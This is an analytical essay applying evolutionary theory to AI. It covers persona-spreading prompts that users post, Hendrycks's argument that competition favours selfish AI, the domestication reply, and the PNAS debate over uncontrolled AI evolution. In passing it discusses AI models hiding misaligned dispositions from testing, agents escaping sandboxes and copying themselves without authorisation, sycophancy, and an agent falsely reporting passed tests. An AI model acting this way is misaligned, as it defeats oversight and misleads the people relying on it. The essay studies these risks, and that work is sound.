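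In Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated people do the copying. Each of 512 users has an assistant running one of three models, with an instruction to be either collective or selfish. After each round of games, a user compares payoffs with a random peer and copies the peer's model and instruction with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

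where $\pi_i$ is the user's payoff and $\pi_j$ the peer's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A user therefore copies an equally successful peer half the time and a much more successful one at most 73% of the time. This is fairly weak selection, but it ran for 2,000 generations. Small random changes to models and instructions favoured neither attitude.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
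|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. Some groups of four happen to contain only collective assistants and do very well, which helps the collective instruction spread. Groups of 64 rarely contain only collective assistants. Users never see the strategy that a peer's assistant follows, so they copy the model and instruction as a pair, and the model writes a new strategy. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so it is better evidence about the direction of selection than about its speed in a real market.

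### Transmission without selection

Text can also change systematically when no version has more successors than another. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) asked a model to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text written by a person. Another instance received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They did this with six models and 20 starting texts, five times each. Every text had exactly one successor, so selection could not have caused any of the changes within a chain.

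The texts changed anyway. Rude or hostile language almost disappeared, whatever the starting text. Texts grew shorter with some models and longer with others. To measure the pull, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text, $z_{50}$, from the same property of the first, $z_0$:

$$z_{50} = I + s\,z_0$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach the value $I/(1-s)$, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Its strength is $1-s$. Suppose $I$ is 400 characters and $s$ is 0.2. After one chain, a text of 2,000 characters ends at 800 characters, and a text of 100 ends at 420. Further chains would bring both close to 500.

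The slope $s$ also measures heritability, so a strong attractor means weak inheritance. When $s$ is near zero, we can learn about the model and the instruction from the last text, but almost nothing about the text that started the chain. Perez and colleagues found the strongest attractors when the model had the most freedom, such as when continuing a text, and the weakest when it only had to rephrase. They also found that the first step doesn't reliably predict the result of many steps. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

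### Personas that users post and recreate

In the spring of 2025, people began posting online about chatbot personas they believed they had awakened. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes searching by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. In a typical case, an account that had shown little interest in AI introduces a named persona, then posts the persona's manifestos until they crowd out the account's other posts. The same motifs recur, including spirals, recursion, flames and alchemical symbols. Users call the human and the persona together a "dyad".

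Two kinds of text circulate in these communities. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in anyone's chatbot. "Spores" are longer records of one persona, which let a user recreate it later or in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced such a persona about half the time.

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a few over the next months and a surge at the start of April. Nearly all seemed to start with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. They became less frequent in August, when OpenAI withdrew that model. These are one person's observations of public posts. They show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is among users who never post.

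Lopez infers that the surge was caused mainly by an update to ChatGPT on March 27, because the better-known sycophantic update came a month later, after the surge had begun. Lopez also infers that most of the personas are parasitic, since they reinforce users' false beliefs and get users to spread more personas, and that the agent is the persona rather than the model. Lopez favors the view that the parasitism is mostly unplanned, but does not rule out deliberate action by the AI.

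One reader replied that the parasite comparison leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a sentient being is asking for help has an ordinary reason to post its messages. The reader said Lopez's approach was like explaining Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Another reader answered that claims of sentience can help a text spread whether or not they are true. Both points seem right, since believing a claim can help lead a person to copy the text even if the claim is false.

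### Persona, prompt, habit or model?

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona could then belong to a pattern that harms users as it spreads. In Hull's terms, the persona is closer to an interactor, because the user's reaction to it determines whether the text behind it gets copied.

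The seeds and spores are the clearest replicators here, because users can paste them exactly or edit them and pass on the edits. The persona is a less clear case, because a model has to rebuild it each time. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that personas correspond to stable regions among the dispositions a model can adopt. If so, a seed could produce a persona without containing it, just by pushing the model into a region that training has already created, and most of the resemblance between two personas would come from the model.

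Some of Lopez's own evidence points that way. Users were upset to find that other people had the same supposedly private insights, and accused those people of copying. Lopez concludes that the themes mostly arose independently, and thinks they may be a sign of what the models want. An attractor of the kind that Perez and colleagues measured would explain the themes without assuming that models want anything. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports similar motifs, including resonance, persistence and a coming convergence, in text that researchers evolved to spread between models. Most of these motifs had little to do with the text's message. They may help a text spread, or models may tend to write this way when they discuss such subjects.

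Messages made of symbols seem to carry meaning poorly between models. When Lopez gave the same message to several models, most found something about cycles, free thought and community, but Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything.

Users also copy methods. They share guides to making spores, so a person can learn the method from one community and use it for a different persona. The method then spreads without the original persona.

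The text also seems to have depended on GPT-4o to spread well, since a reader of Douglas's essay observed that new cases stopped appearing at scale once the model was gone. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o campaigned for its return in August 2025, and OpenAI restored it within days. In Dawkins's terms, the model's weights were an active replicator, because their effects on users led a company to keep running copies of them. The campaign led to more copies of an existing model but produced no new variant.

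An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving several models the circulating seeds, equally mystical prompts with different wording, and ordinary prompts. If only the seeds produced the persona, and editing a seed changed the persona correspondingly, the text would be carrying heritable variation. If any mystical prompt produced the persona in one model and no prompt did in the others, the model would be the main cause. Lopez's trials on ChatGPT 5 are a start, but they lack the comparison prompts.

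Douglas also proposes a test of selection: text that spreads through long private relationships should diverge from text that spreads through mass posting, because different traits help on each route. Douglas would count it against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, though this evidence would be weak if the phenomenon stayed small, since there would have been few rounds of copying. Users and models edit seeds and spores all the time, which counters another reader's objection that these systems do not evolve at all because copies of weights contain no errors.

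### Published text in later training data

A chatbot's words can also reach later models through training data. A user posts them, a developer's program collects the page along with billions of others, and the next model trains on whatever passes the filters. If that model writes similar text and people post it, the cycle can repeat. Unlike in distillation, nobody has to choose the old model as a teacher. Each cycle takes as long as the gap between training runs, so there are far fewer rounds of selection in the same period than when users repost a seed within days.

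According to Lopez, some of the personas' manifestos are explicitly meant to get into training data, but that doesn't show that they succeed. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a clearer sign that small amounts of text can matter. It recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers on a preprint server. Chatbots later presented it to users as a real disorder. However, a chatbot that searches the web may have found the papers while it was answering, in which case nothing was copied into its weights.

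The persona Sydney allows a better test. Sydney was the internal name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its system prompt leaked. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 texts that 12 models wrote under three conditions: no system prompt, the original Bing prompt, and only the words "You are Sydney." A model could build the persona from the original prompt, which describes how Sydney should behave, but the short prompt gives only a name. If the short prompt still produces Sydney's particular manner, and an unrelated name does not, the model must have learned that manner in training.

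It would still be hard to show that the spiral motif spreads in this way. Lopez thinks the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 is the same phenomenon. But Anthropic released that model in May 2025, only weeks after the surge, so posts from the surge can hardly have made up much of its training data. Older writing about mysticism and machine consciousness is a more likely common source. A developer could test whether the motif is inherited by training two small models on the same data, with the spiral posts removed for one.

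Copying through training data is also selective in ways unrelated to the text's original audience. Perez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lost rare material and kept what was most typical. Developers also decide what to filter out, and Lopez and Douglas both recommend removing spiral text. This would stop copying through training data, but people could still paste seeds into existing models.

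### Human–AI pairs as units of selection

If a person and a chatbot affect each other's success for long enough, selection might come to act on the two together. Mitochondria, which power our cells, are one precedent. They descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only as part of the cell. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that humans and AI could undergo a similar transition.

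Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, applies Lewontin's conditions to the human-AI pair. Pairs must produce new pairs, and they must differ in heritable ways that affect how many new pairs they produce. A human and an AI can each reproduce without their pair meeting these conditions. For example, if children take after their parents but choose AIs at random, the pair has little heredity.

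The conditions can come from outside, as Rainey illustrates with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. His colleagues grew mixtures of them in 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an equal balance, which looks yellow, and started two new wells from each. After 35 rounds these mixtures were still yellow. In a control where they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over everywhere. The experimenters' procedure reproduced the mixtures, which had no way to reproduce as mixtures on their own.

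A law could do the same for people and AI. Rainey imagines a society in which everyone must have an AI device, and every child receives one loaded with what the parents' devices have learned. The AI would not need to be part of anyone's DNA. Over generations, selection could favour pairs that work well together, and people and AI might come to depend on each other so much that the law was no longer necessary.

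Current use of AI meets these conditions poorly. Pairs vary, but millions of people use the same weights, so the AI halves differ mainly in saved memories and instructions. Having a child does not create a copy of the parent's assistant. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, but a family that uses ChatGPT resembles most other families in that respect, and heredity requires children's pairs to resemble their parents' pairs more than those of other families. The resemblance would also have to last. If one user in ten changed assistants each year, only about 7% would still have the same one after 25 years, roughly a human generation, and companies replace the models far sooner. AI may affect whether people find partners or have children, but unless pairs are inherited, these effects would not amount to selection on pairs.

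Rainey acknowledges that the same could be said of tools in general. Hammers affect human success, and parents can leave them to their children. Rainey answers that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. That could speed up a transition once user-AI pairs are inherited, but it doesn't cause them to be inherited.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, classes today's language models as systems that persist and change without reproducing. They can alter the conditions under which humans evolve, but they do not form lineages of human–AI pairs. Rainey describes two ways such lineages could arise. AI systems could reproduce independently and then become tied to humans, or human families could pass AI down as part of raising children. Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a transition need not end up in charge,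 and that humans could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria in cells.

Businesses may come closer to Rainey's conditions than families do. They vary and compete, but a business does not normally produce others like itself. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system that someone could copy to a new site. The copy would recruit and train new staff, so the new organisation would resemble the old one without anyone having to wait for children to grow up. The dyads that Lopez describes already do something similar on a small scale when a seed from one dyad draws a stranger into another.

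In both cases, though, only the AI's text or files are passed on directly, and the new people are not offspring of the old ones. If a new branch's success depends on those files, regardless of who works there, selection is acting on the AI system and the staff are part of its environment. Selection acts on the combination of staff and system only if particular people, or particular ways of working, do better with particular systems, and new branches inherit both.

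## The argument that competition will make AI selfish, and the domestication reply

Selection could spread almost any trait in AI, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries will tend to spread selfishness. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. By this definition, a male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner. A program that takes over someone's job is also selfish in this sense.

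### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has six main premises, which do not all concern the same replicator.

1. **AI agents vary.** Companies will adapt agents to their own tasks, and some will set weaker rules than others. One may tell its agent not to break the law, and another may tell it not to get caught. This variation is in the scaffold. It could also be in fine-tuned weights, but not in exact copies of one weights file.
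2. **Later agents resemble earlier ones.** Hendrycks calls this retention and sets a low bar for it. Copying and imitation both count, and so does training a new model from scratch with the old data and architecture. Any replicator will do, including a training recipe, and a loose resemblance with no replicator behind it is also enough.
3. **Some variants spread faster because of their traits.** Buyers choose whole agents, so the agent is the interactor. The replicator has to be something that gains copies when the agent does well, such as the weights, the scaffold or both.
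4. **Competition weakens human control.** Companies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, and countries face similar pressure. What spreads here is the practice of delegating, which is a routine of the kind Nelson and Winter described. It belongs to the company, not the AI.
5. **Selfish agents do better under competition.** An agent that is willing to break the law when no one will notice has more options than an honest one. An agent that is hard to switch off stays in use longer. Here the replicator must carry the disposition itself into later agents, as a line in a prompt or a set of weights could.
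6. **The mechanisms that make animals cooperate will not protect people.** Animals help relatives, which share their genes, and others that can return the favour. AI agents will share more information with each other than with humans, and humans will eventually have little to offer them. This premise requires a replicator that many agents have in common, such as the weights of a popular model.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

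The conclusion follows only if one replicator varies, gains copies and carries the selfish disposition. Suppose a trading firm tells its agent not to get caught, makes a fortune, and rents twice as many instances of the model. The weights have gained copies, but the rule is in the prompt, and a rival that rents the same model does not receive it. The rule could still spread if the rival copied the prompt, hired the person who wrote it, or came up with the same idea, or if the model's developer trained a new version on the firm's records. These are all plausible, but each is an extra step, and the argument doesn't show how often any of them would happen.

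One of Hendrycks's own examples has the same complication. Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built a new browser, Edge, on the technology underlying Chrome. Chrome gained a competitor, but Google's code was also copied into that competitor's product, so whether Chrome gained a rival or offspring depends on whether we count browsers or code. *Darwin's LLMs*, a forum post that makes a similar case to Hendrycks's, says that AI models "are–or embed–replicators", which leaves open whether the models themselves are the replicators. If models only contain replicators, a harmful habit could spread through distillation while the model it started in disappears.

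### The domestication reply

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and when a dog attacks people, its owner often kills it or prevents it from breeding. Many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich use this example to argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. His premises establish selection only in Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes breeding, but his expectation of selfishness comes from animals whose breeding nobody directs.

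Boudry and Friederich think the key question is who controls reproduction. Biologists commonly use this test to tell domesticated animals from wild ones. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. AI systems clearly count as domesticated, because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selects its most lethal AI weapons is also a breeder. The domestication reply therefore implies only that AI will have the traits its selectors choose, whether or not those traits are gentle.

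Hendrycks anticipated this reply. In an appendix, he argues that people nominally in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A developer that breeds selfishness out of its agents may lose customers to one that does not. This argument is stronger than the appeal to Lewontin's conditions because it concerns what selectors will choose under pressure.

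Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce competition has sometimes made dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, regulators set standards, and investigators examine every accident. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early warnings that competition would erode its standards.

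These examples show that competition need not reduce safety, but they depend on conditions that AI may not meet. Plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI agent has misled them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that engineers understand neural networks less well than aircraft. They point out that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, but also mention that potato breeding has often produced poisonous varieties. The breeders had full control over which potatoes reproduced, but they could still select a poisonous one without knowing it.

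### Selfish replicators and selfish individuals

A gene is selfish in Dawkins's sense if its effects lead to more copies of it. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich consider this description technically acceptable but useless, since the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Having such genes doesn't make the spaniel itself selfish.

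Selfish replicators can even build individuals that sacrifice themselves. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours such behaviour. If an action costs the individual $c$ offspring and gives another individual $b$ extra offspring, selection favours it when

$$rb > c$$

where $r$ measures how closely the two are related, from 0 for a random member of the population to 1 for an exact copy. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder can satisfy the rule because the hive is full of its relatives.

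Two instances of the same weights have a relatedness $r$ of 1. Suppose an instance lets its operator shut it down without resistance, and operators like this so much that they start ten more instances of the model. The weights lose one running copy and gain ten, so selection on weights can favour instances that don't try to preserve themselves. But an instance that hides another's mistake also helps the weights if the model stays in use as a result. Hendrycks accepts that selfishness in this sense need not involve self-preservation, but expects AI agents to favour one another over people.

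The prediction changes if the prompt is the replicator. Then two agents with the same weights but different prompts are rivals, and a prompt that makes its agent sabotage the other could be copied more often. So the claim that selection produces selfish AI is incomplete until its author says which replicator benefits and which individual behaves selfishly.

Deception is a harder problem for the domestication reply. An AI agent that already had selfish aims and understood how developers choose between models might behave well until they chose it. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication. But they object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that a Darwinian version would require deception to build up over many generations.

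The first objection is too strong. Selection doesn't have to create the first variant, and training can produce dispositions nobody asked for, as in emergent misalignment. If some models with such a disposition hide it better than others, testing will mainly remove the ones that hide it badly. The second objection is better, because each company releases few new flagship models, which leaves little time for deception to accumulate gradually.

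Boudry and Friederich compare AI that copies itself without supervision to a domestic animal that goes feral. They concede that such systems would probably become selfish and resist being switched off if they varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Even then, they are not sure that selection would be blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors, taking over the breeder's role from humans.

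### *Evolvable AI* and the problem of control

On 20 April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in PNAS. A major transition is a change in what evolves and how it passes on information, such as the origin of cells with nuclei. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes a "breeder scenario", in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem scenario", in which selection arises without that control. The two scenarios match Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI.

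The paper's examples of the ecosystem scenario include Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts that it produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races between them. Tierra shows that selection without human goals can produce harmful behaviour in software, but its programs mutate as they reproduce, unlike copied weights.

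Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that animal breeding is a good guide to AI. Breeders selected for milk, fur or fat cobs of maize, none of which made it harder to control who reproduced. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which people use to keep control of animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the researchers' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates this contrast and adds that harm does not require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having any.

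Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape, but chess programs can only choose moves, while coding agents can write programs and use other computers. A better comparison is a farmer who breeds dogs to be good at opening gates. The dogs may be content to stay, but the fence won't stop one that wants to leave. Selection for ability therefore makes any misaligned trait more dangerous, even if it doesn't create the trait.

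The paper's other main warning is that imperfect control selects for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The institute recommends central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". A simple calculation supports the warning but not the need for perfection. Let an honest model leave one successor on average, and let a misaligned one leave $1+s$ if nobody catches it. If developers catch and discard a fraction $c$ of misaligned models, the misaligned type gains ground only when

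$$(1+s)(1-c) > 1$$

If misaligned models have a 20% advantage, developers need to catch more than one in six to make the type decline. But if developers catch one variant only 5% of the time, it leaves an average of 1.14 successors and spreads, while variants that are easier to catch die out. Testing is therefore safest when it also catches variants that are hard to detect, and when developers don't repeatedly use the same test to choose between thousands of variants.

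A self-copying agent in the wild can spread without outperforming an honest one. If each agent makes 20 copies, the population grows unless defenders delete at least 95% of those copies before they reproduce. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses don't evolve. Boudry also expects well-behaved AI to help find and stop feral AI, but that depends on domestication having worked elsewhere.

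Feral animals also keep much of what breeders gave them. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs are not wolves, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. *Getting Back to Nature* reports that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive in nature, although many animals and plants have gone feral anyway. An escaped AI agent would start with the dispositions its developers selected. It would also need chips and electricity, which people currently control. How long its descendants stayed docile would depend on how quickly they varied and whether docility led to fewer copies.

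### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry's essay also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry then condensed it into a commentary for PNAS, agreeing that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but calling the authors' view of how close it is "overstated". The journal published the commentary with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Reply to Boudry*, dated 2 July 2026. Boudry answered it on a personal blog.

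The precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to environmental damage, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Müller and colleagues conclude that if experts disagree and some expect society to collapse, governments should act on the worst expected outcome. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the principle leaves out what people lose when they give up a technology. Boudry cites countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry allows that a narrower principle might be reasonable for catastrophes, but doubts that expertise in machine learning helps much in predicting whether AI will have goals of its own.

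Despite this disagreement, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, the measure most relevant to the ecosystem scenario. The two sides differ more about how much governments should restrict other AI development.

Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will judge complex AI by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behaviour, without knowing any genetics. The comparison holds for what breeders know, but a missed fault can do far more harm in an AI model than in a dog. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this fault. If operators then run the same weights on 100 million tasks, they should expect about 1,000 disasters. A dog with an equally rare fault is one animal, and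 its puppies may not inherit the fault, whereas every exact copy of the model has it.

They also disagree about what deception is. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry replies that a language model can only appear to deceive, because it has nothing to gain. A moth's false eyespots affect how many copies of its genes survive, but nothing about a deployed model's future spread "depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone".

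That is largely true of an instance, which leaves no successors of its own, but not of weights or prompts. The campaign to restore GPT-4o showed that a model's effects on users can influence how many copies run. A prompt that makes an agent exaggerate its success may also gain copies if customers believe the agent. Boudry is right that this doesn't give the model a motive, but selection doesn't require one, as Boudry also says about the moth.

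Müller and colleagues then cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instruction and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry does not discuss the experiments. One of the blog's readers said that an agent system running OpenAI models had broken out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. Escape removes human control over copying but does not by itself produce heritable variation, so escape and heritable variation need separate tests.

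The last dispute is over the original paper's question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say they meant that people already knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. Neither version of the analogy is much help in estimating how fast AI could evolve.

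On 10 July PNAS published a more practical letter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but argue that regulators need a way to recognise when a system is moving from one to the other. They would check five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist in its successors;
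- whether it has a source of variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
- whether rewards, users, markets or attempts to evade control create selection;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside resources.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories, adapters and merges. They could not release agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and every variant would need a revocable signature. Regulators would then ask whether a system can become a lineage.

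This is the most useful proposal in the exchange because it requires people to identify what is inherited. An agent that saves notes between sessions persists and perhaps varies, but it doesn't reproduce if a person has to start every new agent. But the letter's thresholds are mostly prohibitions, and it gives no numbers for the five properties. One obvious measure would be the average number of working copies that each agent starts without human approval. If that number exceeds one, the population can grow without people. Another would be how strongly those copies inherit differences that affect further copying.

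### Many breeders or an unplanned environment

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's first objection to the domestication reply is that nobody has central control over AI reproduction. Anyone can copy and modify open weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions survive. They argue that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that others keep selecting after a company has finished. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to evade filters.

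Boudry answers that uncoordinated breeding is the historical norm. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about them, and no central programme produced medieval crops. Dogs diverged into many breeds because these people wanted different things. By the same reasoning, having many selectors should make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish. Boudry compares harmful, engagement-seeking AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made addictive for profit, so the harm came from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

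Many selectors produce many breeds only if they keep their lines separate. Suppose 1% of models have some trait. Among half of users, models with the trait leave 1.55 times as many copies per round as models without it, and among the other half they leave 0.55 times as many. If each half copies only its own models, the two groups diverge as Boudry expects, and after 20 rounds more than 98% of the first group's models have the trait and almost none of the second group's do.

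Now suppose all users choose from one shared pool. The trait's average effect is to multiply copies by 1.05, so the opposing preferences nearly cancel out. But the remaining 5% advantage accumulates, and after 100 rounds 57% of all models have the trait, although half of users select strongly against it. For a trait $z$ whose effect on copying is linear, the selection part of the Price equation becomes

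$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\bar{b}\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average effect of the trait on copying across all selectors. Preferences that differ cancel in $\bar{b}$, while preferences and blind spots that most people share do not.

Diversity among users does little to protect against a trait that nearly everyone rewards by accident. People may want very different things from a chatbot but still tend to prefer one that agrees with them, so a pool of models could become sycophantic without anyone choosing that. Darwin called selection that breeders carry out without meaning to "unconscious selection", and placed it between deliberate breeding and selection in nature. *Getting Back to Nature* likewise attributes domestication partly to the unintended effects of human propagation. Selection can therefore be human-controlled, in the sense that people make every copy, and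 still produce a result that none of them chose.

The same can happen when people know what they are choosing but the harm falls on others. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, users who copied more successful peers spread selfish instructions, and nearly everyone ended up worse off. Each user chose with a clear aim, as a breeder does, but the group as a whole selected instructions the way an unplanned environment would.

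Boudry's cigarette example is right about responsibility. If a company selects AI for its addictiveness, we should blame the company rather than evolution. But the example doesn't support the reassuring prediction, because the harmful trait spreads either way. The more important difference between human-controlled and uncontrolled selection is whether people can stop it. If a company learns that its own model flatters users, it can change how it chooses the next one. If thousands of developers share the model, each can stop copying it, but none can make the others do so. If an agent copies itself on computers that nobody supervises, people's dislike of it makes no difference until someone removes it.

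Formal models have not yet settled how much these human choices matter. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives each AI lineage an inherited probability of acting in line with human aims rather than in its own interest. It defines alignment by behaviour and the effects of that behaviour on reproduction, so it assumes nothing about what AI wants. But the model leaves out the organisations that develop and deploy AI, which are the main point of disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that real selection may operate through these organisations.

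### How the replicator changes the argument

Neither side's case is equally strong for everything that people copy in AI. The table compares six replicators with the closest case in biology.

| What is copied | Who decides | Where variants come from | Closest biological case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private weights | The company | Its own training runs | A kennel with one owner |
| Open weights and their derivatives | Thousands of developers | Fine-tuning and merging | Farmers who exchange seed |
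| Prompts and scaffolds | Developers, users and sometimes programs | Rewriting by people and models | Crops that farmers improve every season |
| Text that users repost | Users, mostly without a plan | Edits by users and models | Weeds that spread with the crop |
| A company's practice of delegating to AI | Managers under pressure from rivals | Managers' experiments | None close |
| Agents that copy themselves | No one, once they escape | Changes to their own code or weights, if any | Feral animals |

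The domestication reply works best for private weights, because one company decides whether to copy them, can examine them before release, and can withdraw them. The company's tests may still miss a hidden trait, but there are few generations in which selection could strengthen it.

The domestication reply is weaker for open-weight models. Boudry's multi-breeder picture fits the many fine-tunes that developers make for different purposes, but most of these are one step from a base model that many developers share. A fault in a popular base model can therefore reach thousands of derivatives, whatever their purposes. The derivatives would share the fault through common inheritance rather than convergent evolution, and inheritance could spread a harmful trait faster. It also gives the base model's developer a chance to correct the fault in the next release.

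Prompts and scaffolds fit Hendrycks's fifth premise better than weights do. They are easy to vary, they can be copied within hours, and a line such as "don't get caught" can pass intact from one company to another. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, selection changed prompts markedly in 25 rounds. But people can read a prompt and delete such a line if they find it, whereas a disposition in the weights is harder to find and remove.

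Posts that recreate chatbot personas come closest to the ecosystem scenario today. No one sets the criteria for which posts spread, and users may copy one that harms them. But these posts depend on models that companies control and can withdraw.

In Hendrycks's fourth premise, the replicator is a company's practice of delegating decisions to AI. If companies that delegate more outcompete the rest, the practice spreads. This doesn't itself make any AI selfish, but the delegated decisions can include which agents to run, which prompts to keep and which data to use for the next model. People would then give up the control over reproduction that the domestication reply depends on, even if no AI escaped. Selfish agents could gain ground afterwards if the systems making these choices rewarded them or failed to detect them. This version of the argument requires two rounds of selection, first on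 companies' practices and then on AI agents. It avoids Boudry and Friederich's charge of equivocation because it does not assume that selection is already uncontrolled. But it still depends on companies delegating these particular decisions, and on no regulator or customer making them take the decisions back.

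## Which traits selection would spread

Selection can spread a misaligned trait only if the trait varies among the things people copy, the copies inherit it, and things with the trait tend to leave more copies. The trait can spread without causing the extra copies itself if it tends to occur with another trait that does, as inaccuracy spread with brevity in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

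Whether a trait meets these conditions depends on how people copy it. Suppose a coding agent reports that its tests passed when it never ran them. If it picked up this habit in one conversation, the habit ends with that instance. If the habit is in the weights, it can become more common only if the model displaces others. If it comes from a line in the system prompt, it can spread to any company that copies the prompt. Even then, customers who run the tests themselves won't copy the prompt more because of the habit.

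### Harris's theory of self-designing AI

Inheritance is hardest to predict when AI systems design their own successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris developed a mathematical theory for this case. Biologists often picture evolution as a population moving across a landscape by small, reversible mutations. Harris replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree of programs that grows from a single root program. Each program can design various successors, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. One terabyte of memory could hold any of about $7 \times 10^{2408239965311}$ programs, so a series of redesigns would almost never produce the same one twice.

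Let $Q_{nm}$ be the probability that program $m$, when it designs a successor, designs program $n$. People don't control this probability, which depends on how program $m$ works. They do control its fitness $f_m$, the computing resources they allocate to its descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the abundance of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

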